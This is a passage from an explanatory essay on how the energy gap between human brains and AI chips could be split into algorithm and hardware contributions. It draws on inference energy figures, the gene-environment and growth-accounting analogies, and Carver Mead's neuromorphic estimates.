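# Splitting the Energy Gap Between Brains and Chips into Algorithm and Hardware

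## What is being compared when a brain is called more efficient than a chip?

Neuroscientists and engineers often describe the human brain as the most energy-efficient computer they know of. It talks, plans, drives cars and keeps a body alive on about 20 watts, while one of the chips behind a present-day chatbot can draw seventy times as much. The brain may have a better algorithm (the procedure that turns inputs into outputs, whatever it runs on), better hardware (the physical devices that carry out the procedure, whether neurons or silicon chips), or both. Forecasters of artificial intelligence (AI) want to know how much each contributes, because that suggests how much could still be gained from better software or better chips. But dividing the brain's advantage this way requires knowing its size, which depends on how "efficient" is defined.

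### Neurons and synapses

A neuron is a cell that sends brief electrical pulses, called spikes, to other cells. Molecular pumps in its membrane constantly use energy to push sodium out and potassium in, which keeps the inside of the cell about 60 millivolts below the outside. When enough input arrives, channels in the membrane open, ions rush through, and a spike runs along the cell's output fibre. The fibre ends at synapses, the junctions with other neurons. At a typical synapse, the spike releases a chemical that crosses a tiny gap and raises or lowers the voltage of the next cell. That cell adds up its inputs and fires its own spike if its voltage climbs far enough. Synapses strengthen or weaken with use, and much of learning consists of these changes.

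The human brain has about 86 billion neurons. Chiel, Coggan and colleagues (2026) estimate in *Brain-inspired energy efficient technologies for next-generation artificial intelligence* that a neuron in the cognitive areas receives around 10,000 inputs. Neurons elsewhere have far fewer, especially the tiny, numerous ones in the cerebellum, and the usual estimates for the whole brain range from 10^14 to 10^15 synapses.

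The average neuron fires about four times a second, although in theory it could fire 500 times, according to Quanta Magazine's *How Much Energy Does It Take To Think?* When a spike arrives at a synapse (a synaptic event), the synapse releases neurotransmitter only about one time in five. Zahid Padamsey, a neuroscientist at Weill Cornell Medicine-Qatar, told the magazine that this saves energy. A neuron would transmit the most information at about 250 spikes a second, but it transmits the most information per unit of ATP, the molecule that cells use as fuel, at fewer than 10.

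The brain makes up about 2% of the body's weight but uses about 20% of its energy. Quanta Magazine attributes at least half of the brain's energy use to keeping membranes charged. The review *The restless brain* gives 60–80% for signalling between neurons, with a warning about the basis of the estimate. The two figures overlap because the pumps that keep membranes charged use much of their energy moving ions back after signals.

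### Chips, FLOP and transformers

Chatbots run on graphics processing units (GPUs) and similar chips, which contain thousands of small arithmetic units that work in parallel. Their main operation is the multiply-accumulate, which multiplies two numbers and adds the product to a running total. Engineers measure this work in FLOP. One FLOP is a single arithmetic operation on numbers with a fractional part, so a multiply-accumulate is two FLOP, and FLOP/s is the number of FLOP a machine performs per second. Wickham (2026), in *What's the environmental impact of my AI usage?*, uses power figures of about 1.4 kilowatts for one current Nvidia GB300 chip and 12.7 kilowatts for a server with eight of them plus processors, networking and storage. The chip therefore draws about as much power as 70 brains, and the server about as much as 635.

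The program on those chips is usually a transformer, the type of neural network behind nearly all present chatbots. A transformer cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words (500 tokens make about 400 words), and turns each token into a long list of numbers. The lists pass through a stack of layers. In each layer, an operation called attention compares every token with the ones before it and mixes in what is relevant, and further steps multiply the lists by large tables of fixed numbers called weights. The last layer produces a probability for every possible next token. The system picks one, appends it to the text and repeats the process, so every token of an answer takes another pass through the network. Training is the long process that sets the weights, and inference is running the finished model.

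Chiel and colleagues contrast the GPU with the brain in terms of density. The GPU multiplies whole tables of numbers, whereas in the cortex each neuron connects to a small fraction of the others and most neurons are silent at any moment. This contrast has weakened because many recent models are "mixtures of experts", which use only a small part of the network for any one prompt.

### A ratio for a stated task

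The energy gap, as the term will serve here, is a ratio:

energy gap = energy that a silicon system uses on a task ÷ energy that a brain uses on the same task

A gap above 1 means the brain is more efficient, and a gap below 1 means the chip is. A gap of 1,000 is three orders of magnitude, or three factors of ten.

Comparing watts does not give this ratio, because a watt is a rate of energy use. Chiel and colleagues correctly note that the brain uses less than a millionth of the power of the world's largest supercomputer, but nobody has timed the two on the same task. A GPU server also answers many people at once, while a brain does more or less one thing at a time. Getting from power to energy requires a task, the time it takes and, on a shared machine, the share of the machine it occupies.

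Engineers usually compare chips by energy per operation, in joules per FLOP. The energy per task is that figure multiplied by the number of operations the task takes. A machine that uses very little energy per operation can therefore still use more energy per task than another machine, if its algorithm needs many more operations. Energy per task can also fall a lot while the chips barely change. *Measuring the environmental impact of delivering AI at Google Scale* (Elsworth, Huang and colleagues, 2025) reports that the energy of the median text prompt to Gemini, Google's AI assistant, fell 33-fold in one year. It attributes a factor of 23 to improvements in the models and 1.4 to busier machines. Together these make a factor of 32, which on the paper's accounting leaves very little for better chips.

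Energy per operation has no agreed meaning for a brain, because nobody has settled what counts as one brain operation. The brain's FLOP-equivalent, the FLOP/s a computer would need to match its performance, can therefore only be estimated. Energy per task avoids this problem, because for a human it is the time spent on the task multiplied by the brain's power use, 20 watts.

### Half an hour of writing

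Suppose a person writes a page, about 400 words, in half an hour. At 20 watts, the brain uses 10 watt-hours (Wh). A chatbot can also write a page, and there are several figures for the energy it uses. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in June 2025 that an average ChatGPT query uses 0.34 Wh, but did not explain how he got the number. Two months later, Elsworth and colleagues at Google reported that the median Gemini text prompt in May 2025 used 0.24 Wh, based on measurements in Google's working data centres. *The environmental impact of ICT in the era of data* (2026) gives 0.42 Wh for an answer of 500 tokens, about the length of the person's page. The newest comparison, Bahi's *TokWatt* (2026), draws on 134 published estimates and gives 0.34 Wh for a short chat answer, with a range of 0.16 to 0.99 Wh.

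So the chip uses far less energy per page than the brain. The three central figures for the energy gap are between 0.02 and 0.04, meaning the brain uses 24 to 42 times as much. Even at the top of Bahi's range, it uses ten times as much.

Part of this lead depends on assumptions that may not hold. The energy comparison is valid only if either page would serve the same purpose, and a page that someone has to rewrite does not. The chatbot also needs a person to ask the question and read the result. If that takes three minutes, the person's brain uses 1 Wh, several times what the chatbot itself used. The half hour assumed for the writer is a guess. If the writer needs only ten minutes, the writer's brain uses 3.3 Wh, which narrows the lead to about tenfold.

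The 33 estimates for a short chat answer in Bahi's collection range from 0.032 to 3.3 Wh, a factor of 100, mostly because they mix small models with large ones and old guesses with recent measurements. The five estimates that describe a default consumer assistant, or a typical large-scale deployment, lie within a factor of 1.8 of one another. TechRadar's *Today I learned a single Google Gemini query uses about five drops* notes that no independent party has verified Google's number, and reports that two researchers, Shaolei Ren and Alex de Vries-Gao, object to Google comparing its median with their averages. The median does hide the expensive prompts. Elsworth and colleagues chose it because a few prompts with very high token counts, or on little-used models, pull the average up. For one ordinary page the median is a sensible choice, though the typical prompt may well ask for less than a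 page.

The result depends far more on the task. Dividing the silicon system's energy by 20 watts gives the time a brain could run on that energy. A person who finishes the task sooner than that has used less energy than the machine. The energies below come from Bahi, and the times are those energies divided by 20 watts.

| Task | Energy on silicon (range) | A brain runs on that for |
|---|---|---|
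| Classify one image | 0.0079 Wh (0.0068–0.0090) | 1.4 seconds |
| Short chat answer | 0.34 Wh (0.16–0.99) | 1 minute |
| Longer chat answer, about 1,000 tokens | 2.3 Wh (0.97–3.2) | 7 minutes |
| Answer from a reasoning model | 4.7 Wh (1.1–34) | 14 minutes |
| One task for a coding agent | 150 Wh (60–290) | 7.5 hours |

Most people recognise a picture in a second or less, so the brain is as efficient on images or slightly more so. On long multiplication it is far less efficient than a pocket calculator. A reasoning model, which writes a long hidden chain of intermediate steps before answering, uses about half as much energy as the person writing for half an hour, but over three times as much at the upper end of its range.

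The row for the coding agent, a model that works through a job by itself by running commands and reading the results, is based on the climate scientist Zeke Hausfather's count of the tokens in eight weeks of his own work with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. *Una giornata di Claude Code consuma più di due frigoriferi* (Bai, 2026) reports that his 1,138 typed prompts set off some 14,000 calls to the model. Each prompt consumed 2.9 million tokens on average, compared with about a thousand for a plain chat exchange. The model wrote only 0.4% of the tokens, while 96% were accumulated context that the agent was re-reading. The agent uses less energy than a programmer only if the job would have taken the programmer more than a working day, and many single prompts would surely have taken less. The estimate is uncertain because it rests on one man's logs and on an assumption about how little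 energy a model needs to re-read a stored token, a figure that no company has disclosed.

### The whole brain, or only the effort

The 10 Wh in the example is the whole brain's energy use for the page, but the brain would have used nearly all of that energy anyway. Sharna Jamadar, a neuroscientist at Monash University, and her colleagues reviewed studies of the brain's glucose use and blood flow and concluded that effortful, goal-directed work takes only about 5% more energy than rest, Quanta Magazine reports. This is well supported; *The restless brain* also gives "often less than 5%" and credits the original observation to Louis Sokoloff, Seymour Kety and their co-workers more than fifty years ago.

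Five per cent of the brain's 20 watts is 1 watt, so half an hour of effort uses 0.5 Wh. The chatbot's 0.34 Wh then gives a gap of 0.7, and across Bahi's range the gap runs from 0.3 to 2. Counting only this share of the brain's power reduces a thirtyfold lead to rough parity, although the writer and the machine are doing the same work as before.

Each figure is reasonable for a different question. The effort alone is the energy that writing added to the day's total, but the energy needed to run a system that is able to write includes the resting brain. An uncharged neuron cannot respond to anything. *Neuroscience of Behavior* adds that much of the activity at rest maintains plans, predictions and goals, which a writer certainly uses. However, Jordan Theriault, a neuroscientist at Northeastern University, told Quanta Magazine that most of the brain's energy goes to managing the body, and a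 chatbot has no body to manage. Researchers do not know how the resting load divides between these jobs, so they cannot cleanly subtract the part unrelated to thinking. One could also count the whole body, since a brain does not write without one. If 20 watts is a fifth of the body's resting use, the body runs on about 100 watts and writing the page takes 50 Wh.

A comparison should count baseline energy for both the brain and the chip, or for neither. An idle GPU also draws power, and a working GPU draws more on top of that baseline. Google's 0.24 Wh includes the baseline, while the brain's 0.5 Wh counts only the extra energy used for mental effort, which biases the comparison in the brain's favor.

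### The chip, the data centre and the training

Of the 0.24 Wh that Elsworth and colleagues report per prompt, the AI chips used 0.14 Wh, the ordinary processors and memory beside them 0.06, idle machines kept ready for surges in demand 0.02, and cooling and power conversion 0.02. Counting only the chips in the most efficient tenth of data centres, which is close to what many published benchmarks do, gives 0.10 Wh for the same prompt. Few estimates are as complete as Google's. Of the 132 in Bahi's collection that give an energy value, 127 include the chips and 112 include the rest of the server, but only one fully includes the idle machines.

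Depending on which of these boundaries are used, the ratio of machine energy to human energy for one page ranges from 0.002 (the bare chips against the writer's whole body) to about 0.5 (Google's full figure against the writer's effort alone). This 240-fold range excludes training.

Altman raised this point in a February 2026 interview with the Indian Express, calling it unfair to compare the energy of training a model with the energy a person needs for one answer, since a person takes "20 years of life and all of the food you eat during that time" to become capable of answering. He said the fair comparison is between a trained model and a grown human on a single question. Outlook Business' *OpenAI’s Sam Altman Rebuts ChatGPT Energy-Guzzle Claims* quotes him as saying that AI "has already caught up" on that measure, while Complex's *OpenAI’s Sam Altman Defends AI’s Energy Costs* has "probably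 caught up" and points out that he offered no source. The arithmetic above supports his claim for a short chat answer, unless one counts only the brain's extra effort, but often does not support it for the coding agent.

His point about upbringing can also be quantified. At 20 watts, a brain uses 3.5 megawatt-hours (MWh) in 20 years, and the whole body uses about 17.5 MWh. *The environmental impact of ICT in the era of data* cites 7,200 MWh for training GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023. That is about as much energy as 2,000 brains, or 400 whole bodies, use in 20 years. By that comparison, the brain looks very efficient.

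But a model's training energy is spread over the answers it gives to all its users, while a brain's learning energy is spread over one person's work. According to the same source, ChatGPT handled more than 2.5 billion queries a day in July 2025, using about 750 MWh a day, so ten days of answering used more energy than the training had. Spread over a year of such traffic, the 7,200 MWh of training adds 0.008 Wh to the 0.24 Wh used for each answer. Spread over a working life of 80,000 hours, the brain's 3.5 MWh adds 22 Wh to each half-hour, which brings the written page to 32 Wh. Counting the learning on both sides therefore triples the chip's lead. This result depends on heavy use. If a model is replaced after ten days of that traffic, training adds about 0.3 Wh to each answer, which more than doubles the energy per answer.

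Besides childhood, Altman counted the evolution of the hundred billion or so people who have ever lived. Nobody has an energy figure for that. The matching figure for the chatbot is no clearer, because it would have to include the abandoned training runs, the decades of research behind the transformer, and the text the model learned from, nearly all of it written by people whose brains each use 20 watts.

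## Why do two correct calculations split the same gap differently?

Suppose two people answer all of those questions the same way. They pick the same task, demand the same quality of answer, draw the same boundary around the brain and the machine, and agree that the machine uses 1,000 times as much energy. They then ask how much of that factor comes from the brain's algorithm. One may calculate that the brain's algorithm is ten times worse than the machine's, and the other that it is a million times better, without either making a mistake.

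### Four energies

E(a,h) is the energy that algorithm a needs on hardware h to do a fixed task at a fixed quality. The algorithm can be a transformer (T) or the brain's (B), and the hardware can be a GPU (G) or neurons (N), which gives four energies. Engineers can measure E(T,G), and physiologists can measure E(B,N). The other two, E(B,G) and E(T,N), are crossed cases, in which one system's algorithm runs on the other's hardware. Nobody has run either, because nobody knows the brain's algorithm well enough to program it or can build a transformer out of living cells.

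The numbers in this table are invented. They keep the arithmetic easy and do not estimate anything.

| Invented example | On a GPU (G) | On neurons (N) |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer (T) | 1,000 J | 1,000,000 J (crossed case) |
| Brain's algorithm (B) | 10,000 J (crossed case) | 1 J |

The energy gap uses only the two observed cells: E(T,G) ÷ E(B,N) = 1,000. Splitting it means getting from one observed cell to the other by changing one thing at a time, and that can only happen by way of a crossed case. Changing the algorithm first goes through the brain's algorithm on a GPU:

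gap = [E(T,G) ÷ E(B,G)] × [E(B,G) ÷ E(B,N)] = 0.1 × 10,000 = 1,000

Changing the hardware first goes through a transformer on neurons:

gap = [E(T,G) ÷ E(T,N)] × [E(T,N) ÷ E(B,N)] = 0.001 × 1,000,000 = 1,000

A factor below 1 is a loss. On the algorithm-first route, the brain's algorithm is a tenfold loss and its hardware a 10,000-fold gain. On the hardware-first route, the hardware is a thousandfold loss and the algorithm a millionfold gain. In both calculations, the crossed energy appears once in a numerator and once in a denominator, so it cancels. The product is 1,000 whatever the crossed energy is, so even a wildly wrong guess about it doesn't change the total.

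The algorithm's factor is 0.1 if we compare the two algorithms on a GPU and 1,000,000 if we compare them on neurons. Both comparisons are sensible, and "the algorithm's contribution" could mean either one.

### When the routes agree

The two routes give the algorithm the same factor only if

E(T,G) ÷ E(B,G) = E(T,N) ÷ E(B,N)

In words, the transformer must cost the same multiple of what the brain's algorithm costs, whichever hardware runs them both. Taking logarithms turns this into a condition on the whole table. The routes agree exactly when

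log E(a,h) = α(a) + β(h)

where α depends only on the algorithm and β only on the hardware. If log E has this form, β drops out of any comparison made on one kind of hardware, and the algorithm's log factor is α(T) − α(B) on both. Conversely, if the two factors are equal, one can set α(B) to 0, β(h) to log E(B,h) and α(T) to the log of the shared factor, and the sum reproduces all four cells.

The condition holds when every algorithm is just a number of identical operations and each kind of hardware uses a fixed amount of energy per operation. Energy is then the number of operations times the joules per operation, so its logarithm is the sum of an algorithm term and a hardware term. The condition fails when the energy per operation depends on which operations the algorithm uses, or in what pattern.

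The interaction term measures how badly it fails. Starting from the transformer on a GPU in the invented table, a change of algorithm alone multiplies efficiency by 0.1, and a change of hardware alone multiplies it by 0.001. If the two changes had nothing to do with each other, making both would multiply efficiency by 0.0001. In fact it rises 1,000-fold. The missing factor of ten million is the part of the gain that appears only when algorithm and hardware change together:

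interaction = [E(B,G) × E(T,N)] ÷ [E(T,G) × E(B,N)] = 10,000,000

In orders of magnitude, the algorithm contributes −1, the hardware −3 and the interaction +7, for a total of 3. The interaction is also the ratio between the algorithm's factor on neurons and its factor on a GPU, so it is exactly the amount by which the two people disagreed.

### Averaging the two routes

An obvious compromise is to average the two splits. This gives the Shapley value, which Lloyd Shapley devised to divide a team's winnings among its members. Each member's share is the average of what it adds on joining, taken over every order in which the members could have joined. Here there are only two orders. The algorithm adds −1 order of magnitude if it is counted first and 6 if second, an average of 2.5. The hardware adds −3 if first and 4 if second, an average of 0.5. The shares sum to the full gap of 3 orders of magnitude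 and correspond to factors of about 316 and 3.2.

The method's shares always add up to the gap, nobody has to choose an order, and the average is the right answer when there is no interaction. Researchers who study AI progress use it for these reasons. *Algorithmic progress in computer vision* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2022) fits a formula that relates the errors of image classifiers to training computation, data and date. The formula is nonlinear, so its coefficients don't give the shares directly, and the paper uses Shapley values. Algorithms account for 70.6% of the improvement between AlexNet, the model that set off the deep-learning boom in 2012, and the later ResNeXt-101, but 24.9% between ResNeXt-101 and the still later BiT-L. The formula makes it possible to work out results for combinations that nobody had trained, but there is no such formula for brains and chips.

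In the earlier table, the average factor of 316 does not match the algorithm's effect on either kind of hardware. Consider a different invented table with the same two observed cells, in which the brain's algorithm uses 3.2 J on a GPU and a transformer uses 316 J on neurons. Here there is no interaction, because the brain's algorithm cuts energy use 316-fold on either kind of hardware, and the Shapley shares are again 2.5 and 0.5. An engineer running GPUs would want to know which table is true, since adopting the brain's algorithm would cut energy use 316-fold in this table but raise it tenfold in the earlier one.

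A little algebra shows why. The algorithm's Shapley share is

½ × [log gap + log(E(T,N) ÷ E(B,G))]

so, for a known gap, the split depends entirely on the ratio of the two energies that nobody has measured. If a transformer on neurons cost 1,000 times more than in the first table, the algorithm's share would go from 2.5 orders of magnitude to 4 and the hardware's from 0.5 to −1, although both real systems would use exactly the energy they used before.

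The split also depends on the scale. If we average the first table in joules instead of orders of magnitude, the algorithm saves about 495,500 J and the hardware adds about 494,500 J, although the total saving is 999 J. Logarithms suit a gap defined as a ratio, but using them is a choice, and a table with no interaction between algorithm and hardware on one scale generally has some on the other.

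### Genes and environments

Biologists long ago met the same problem when they asked how much of a trait comes from genes and how much from the environment. Their version of the four-cell table is the reaction norm, which lists the trait that each genotype (genetic make-up) develops in each environment. *Why does the magnitude of genotype‐by‐environment interaction vary?* defines an interaction as reaction norms that are not parallel. Plotted as lines, the norms may only spread apart, or they may cross, so that the better genotype in one environment is the worse one in another. If algorithms are genotypes and hardware is the environment, the first invented table is a crossing, because the transformer uses less energy than the brain's algorithm on the GPU but more on neurons.

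The classic statement of the problem is Richard Lewontin's *The analysis of variance and the analysis of causes* (1974). Lewontin, a geneticist, had already attacked the psychologist Arthur Jensen for attributing a difference in IQ scores between black and white people to genes, as *Diversity and its causes* recounts. His 1974 paper took up the general problem of inferring causes from such statistics. If two men build a wall by each laying bricks, he argued, we can measure each man's share by counting his bricks. But if one man mixes the mortar and the other lays the bricks, it is absurd to measure their shares by comparing the volumes of mortar and bricks. Likewise, a plant's height can't be divided into a part due to water and a part due to fertiliser. Lewontin concluded that when causes interact to produce a single outcome, it is "conceptually impossible" to assign a quantity to each.

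Geneticists got around this problem by studying differences within a population instead of individuals. Analysis of variance estimates how much of the variation in a trait goes with differences in genes, how much with differences in environment, and how much with neither alone. Lewontin objected that this replaces the original question with one whose answer depends on how common each genotype and environment is. The invented table shows that the same objection applies to the Shapley average. In a population with equal numbers of all four combinations, the average difference between transformers and brain algorithms is 2.5 orders of magnitude, exactly the Shapley share. If nine in ten systems of each kind ran on GPUs, the average difference would be 0.9 × (−1) + 0.1 × 6 = −0.3, and the brain's algorithm would look slightly worse than the transformer. The Shapley average therefore amounts to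 assuming that half the systems of each kind run on neurons.

Lewontin also pointed out that removing one source of variation can increase the total variation, which could not happen if the analysis really separated the causes. The same thing happens in the table. The logarithms of its four cells are 3, 4, 6 and 0, with a variance of about 4.7. If everything runs on neurons, so that hardware no longer varies, only the 6 and 0 remain, and their variance is 9.

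Lewontin allowed one exception. If the differences between genotypes are the same in every environment, the shares mean what people take them to mean, and the make-up of the population stops mattering. This is the same as requiring log E to be a sum, but for a trait instead of log E. Defenders of the method said that such a sum is at least a first approximation, as the first terms of a Taylor series approximate a complicated curve. Lewontin answered that a Taylor series is good near the point around which it is expanded, so this defence supports the result only for small departures from the present average. He doubted that real traits were even roughly additive. When Theodosius Dobzhansky and Boris Spassky raised fruit-fly larvae at three temperatures, the survival curves of different genotypes crossed repeatedly. For complex human traits he thought the measurement impossible, because nobody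 can raise the same genotype in a variety of environments. The same data are missing for brains and chips, for a similar reason.

Some questions about shares do have answers, and the philosopher of science Elliott Sober looked for what sets them apart. *Apportioning causal responsibility* (Sober, 2010; first published in 1988) opens by asking whether a charged particle's acceleration is due more to gravity or to electricity. This can be answered in classical physics. Newton's law gives the gravitational force from the masses, Coulomb's law gives the electrical force from the charges, and the two forces add. Each force can be calculated without reference to the other, and the gravitational force would be the same if the particle lost its charge.

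All four cells are in joules, but joules measure the joint result of algorithm and hardware, just as centimetres measure a plant's height. An algorithm uses no energy without hardware to run it, and hardware does no task without an algorithm, so the two have no separate amounts of energy to add up.

Northcott (2006), in *Causal efficacy and the analysis of variance*, does not share Lewontin's conclusion that the whole search is useless. He calls it widely accepted that neither genes nor environment deserves particular credit for a single case, but thinks that one of them may well be responsible for more of the variation in a population. He objects to using analysis of variance to measure this, and proposes a replacement in a later paper. The replacement helps where there is a population to study, but the energy gap is a comparison between two systems, which is much closer to the single case.

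### The same sum in economics

Economists have been splitting growth in this way for about seventy years, and they have thought harder than anyone about when they are entitled to. They want to know how much of a country's growth comes from having more workers and machines, and how much from using them better. Hulten (2001), in *Total Factor Productivity*, credits the standard theory to a 1957 paper by Robert Solow, who wrote output as Q = A × F(K,L). F is a function of capital K and labour L, and A multiplies whatever F yields. In growth rates this becomes

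growth of Q = (capital's share of income × growth of K) + (labour's share of income × growth of L) + growth of A

Statisticians can observe everything except the last term, so they get it by subtraction. American private business output grew by 3.4% a year from 1948 to 1996, while labour grew by 1.4% and capital by 3.7%. With weights of about 0.35 for capital and 0.65 for labour, the inputs account for 2.2 points of output growth and productivity for the remaining 1.2, which matches the official result. Moses Abramovitz, one of the first to calculate this remainder, called it a "measure of our ignorance", though economists often read it as technology.

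Richard Nelson of Columbia University raised Lewontin's objection in economic terms in 1981. As *Technology and Growth*, in Issues in Science and Technology, summarises his argument, dividing up the credit among capital, skills and technology makes little sense if they are complements, meaning that more of one makes the others more productive. New machines carry new technology into the factory, and educated workers help it spread. Abramovitz had made a similar point in 1952, and Nelson (1994), *An Agenda for Formal Growth Theory*, quotes his observation that putting new knowledge to use "virtually always involves some gross investment".

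The best reply is that complements alone do not make the split ambiguous. In Solow's equation, more capital can make labour more productive, and the split between inputs and technology is still unique, provided that A multiplies output by the same proportion at every combination of capital and labour. Economists call such a change neutral. This matches the condition on log E, since a neutral improvement in algorithms would cut energy use by the same factor on every kind of hardware. Hulten proved in 1973 that the growth formula gives a unique measure of productivity only if it derives from a suitable production function, and he adds that the measure generally depends on the path the economy took if technical change favours one input over another. So the split is a fact about the world in some cases and an accounting convention in others, and evidence can in principle decide which.

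When neutrality holds only roughly, growth accountants can still limit the problem by working in small steps. If technology improves by 2% in a year and inputs grow by 3%, any interaction is on the order of 2% × 3%, or 0.06%, so it hardly matters which change one counts first. Adding up the yearly results gives a total for the path the economy actually followed, without having to imagine a different one.

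This has the same limits that Lewontin saw in the Taylor series. In Hulten's example, an economy moves from one state to another and returns by a different path, but its productivity index does not return to its starting value. The same happens in the invented table if we go from the transformer on a GPU to the brain by the algorithm-first route and come back by reversing the hardware-first route. We end where we started, but the algorithm's entries add up to −1 − 6 = −7 orders of magnitude and the hardware's to 4 + 3 = 7, which would mean that algorithms had become ten million times worse and hardware ten million times better.

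Dividing the change into small steps does not remove the ambiguity, because the split still depends on the path. Suppose the gain in orders of magnitude, after a fraction x of the change in algorithm and a fraction y of the change in hardware, is −x − 3y + 7xy, which fits all four cells. If algorithm and hardware advance in step, the accumulated shares are 2.5 for the algorithm and 0.5 for the hardware, the same as the Shapley average. If the hardware lags, with y equal to x², the shares are about 1.3 for the algorithm and 1.7 for the hardware, so the hardware now has the larger share.

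It is hard to tell whether a change is neutral, even with hundreds of language models to compare. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) estimated that the computation needed for a given performance halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. Its model treats better algorithms as multiplying the size of the network and the amount of text, and hence effective compute (the amount of computation multiplied by how efficiently software uses it). The multiplier grows with time and does not depend on scale. The paper also tested versions in which algorithms change how performance scales with size. These predicted held-out results nearly as well, explaining 88 to 91% of the variation compared with about 91% for the first model, so the data barely favoured its simpler assumption.

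There is direct evidence that the gain from a better algorithm depends on how much computation is used. Ho and colleagues calculated that Chinchilla scaling, an improved recipe for dividing computation between a bigger network and more text, saves a factor of two to four depending on the size of the model. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) attributes, by extrapolation, 88% of the gains it measures between 2017 and 2023, in logarithms, to Chinchilla scaling and the earlier switch to transformers from LSTMs, an older design that reads text one token after another. Both changes help more at larger scale. Much of what looks like steady progress in algorithms may therefore be a joint effect of better algorithms and growing computing budgets, which neither would have produced alone.

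These interactions are between an algorithm and the amount of computation, and an interaction with the kind of hardware could be milder or far more severe. A drift between two and four is also far smaller than the invented table's swing from 0.1 to 1,000,000. Engineers changed chips and software a little at a time and left records of most of the steps, but no such sequence of working machines connects the transformer and the brain. A growth accountant who wanted to split this gap would have to invent a path along which to add up the changes.

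## Where does the algorithm end and the hardware begin?

Filling in the four energies requires deciding whether each feature of a system belongs to the algorithm or to the hardware. A smaller transistor counts as hardware because it saves energy for any program, and a method that reaches the same answer with a tenth of the multiplications counts as algorithm because it saves energy on any machine. But many of the features that separate chips from brains, and today's chips from those of ten years ago, are harder to classify because they save energy only for some programs and only on some machines.

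### Mead's missing million

In *Neuromorphic Electronic Systems* (1990), Carver Mead, a chip designer at the California Institute of Technology, tried to work out where a computer's energy goes. He started with an ordinary microprocessor, which did about 10 million operations a second on about 1 watt, or 10^-7 joules (J) per operation. For the brain, he counted each pulse arriving at a synapse as one operation. By his count, 10^15 synapses each received about ten pulses a second, so the brain did 10^16 operations a second on "a few watts". That is about 10^-16 J per operation, which made the brain a billion times more efficient. Mead expected silicon to improve by another factor of 100 before it reached physical limits, which would still leave the brain 10 million times more efficient than the best digital technology he could imagine.

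The brain uses 20 watts rather than a few, which reduces the estimated gap from a factor of a billion to about 50 million. Mead's explanation of the gap matters more here than its exact size.

The transistors themselves explained little of the gap. To switch a small transistor, a chip has to charge the transistor's gate, which took about 10^-13 J in 1990. Mead expected this to fall to 10^-15 J within ten years, not far above the energy the brain uses per synaptic event. A digital operation used a million times as much energy as switching one transistor. He attributed a factor of 100 to wires, because a signal has to charge the whole wire leading to the gate, and the wire takes most of the charge. The remaining factor of 10,000 was the number of transistors a digital chip switches per operation.

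Mead concluded that the gap came mainly from the way computers use their devices. To reduce the energy lost in the wires, he proposed making algorithms more local, so that data would not have to travel across the chip, and he reported that digital chips designed this way used 10 to 100 times less power. To address the factor of 10,000, he wanted to multiply using the physics of the transistor instead of building multiplication out of logic gates.

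Wires are as physical as anything else on a chip. But if a different algorithm would make most of the traffic on them unnecessary, the waste is arguably the algorithm's fault. Mead's nine orders of magnitude consist of three for the devices, two for the wires and four for the transistors per operation. The algorithm's share depends on where one puts each item:

| Where the border runs | Algorithm | Hardware |
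|---|---|---|
| Everything on the chip is hardware | 0 | 9 |
| Losses that a more local algorithm would avoid belong to the algorithm | 2 | 7 |
| The way a system represents and combines numbers is algorithm too | 6 | 3 |

All three rows use the same figures, and none requires a crossed case. They differ only in what they count as "algorithm" and "hardware". Mead divided systems into three levels instead of two: elementary functions, the representation of information, and organising principles. He called these levels somewhat arbitrary and thought all three had to work together.

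The silicon retina that his colleague Misha Mahowald built shows how the levels overlap. The physicist Ernst Mach had described the computation in 1868. A point looks bright or dark depending on how its light compares with the average of the points around it, with near neighbours counting most. A digital computer would fetch each neighbour's value, multiply it by a weight and add up the results. On the retina chip, each light sensor feeds a grid of resistors that connects it to its six neighbours. Current spreads through the grid until the voltage at each point settles at the weighted average, and an amplifier outputs the difference between the sensor's signal and that average.

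Mach's sentence is an algorithm by any definition, and both machines can carry it out. But the analog chip does not perform the multiplications and additions that a programmer would write down, because currents add up when they flow into the same wire. Mead estimated that such chips used about 10^-11 J per operation, 10,000 times less than digital chips made with the same technology and 100,000 times more than the brain. He was counting the operations that a digital computer would have needed for the same result.

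### The ten-megawatt forecast

Mead multiplied the brain's 10^16 operations a second by the 10^-9 J per operation he expected of the ultimate digital chip, and forecast that such a machine would need 10 megawatts to match that rate. Present chips need about 10,000 times less power.

Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia touts benefits of its DSX MaxLPS site power management approach* (2026) reports Nvidia's claim that a 100-megawatt data centre can hold 40,000 of its new Rubin chips and deliver up to 2 × 10^21 FLOP/s in a 4-bit number format. That is 2 × 10^13 FLOP per joule. The magazine assumes Nvidia estimated this figure instead of measuring it, and expects much lower performance on real workloads.

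The previous generation gives a similar figure. Bill Dally, Nvidia's chief scientist, lists the B200 at 2 × 10^16 FLOP/s in the slides of a 2024 talk, *DL Efficiency Through Technology*. If it drew the 1.4 kilowatts of its successor, the GB300, that would be 1.4 × 10^13 FLOP per joule. SemiAnalysis, a chip-industry research firm, points out that Nvidia's headline figures assume the chip can skip half of its multiplications. For example, Nvidia quotes 1,979 trillion FLOP/s for the H100 on that assumption, but its ordinary speed is 989 trillion. Halving the B200's figure too gives 7 × 10^12 FLOP per joule, so 10^13 is a reasonable round number for peak performance.

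At that efficiency, 10^15 FLOP/s, a common round figure for the brain's FLOP-equivalent, takes 100 watts, and Mead's own rate of 10^16 takes 1 kilowatt. A machine that matches the brain's rate of operations may still be unable to do what a brain does.

Part of the forecast failed because Mead was too pessimistic about physics. Transistors in 1990 measured about a micrometre, and he thought the smallest that could work would be about a tenth of that size. Manufacturers have since made much smaller ones.

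But "operation" also came to mean something smaller. Mead counted steps of a general-purpose microprocessor, each of which included fetching and decoding an instruction. The Rubin figure counts single 4-bit multiplications and additions, and one instruction sets off a great many of them. A 4-bit multiplication also takes much less work than a 32-bit one, because the circuit multiplies every digit of one number by every digit of the other, as in long multiplication. That takes 1,024 one-bit products for two 32-bit whole numbers and 16 for two 4-bit ones.

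By Mead's figures, the brain performs 10^16 synaptic events per joule, so its lead over chips in operations per joule has fallen from a factor of a billion to about a thousand. As late as 2013, Hasler and Marr, in *Finding a roadmap to achieve large neuromorphic hardware systems*, put biology's energy efficiency eight to nine orders of magnitude above the limit they foresaw for digital chips. Some of the fall since then comes from better chips, and the rest comes from lower-precision operations. Operations per joule can't measure the hardware alone, because each operation does less work when programmers find a way to use less precision.

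### Nvidia's factor of 5,000

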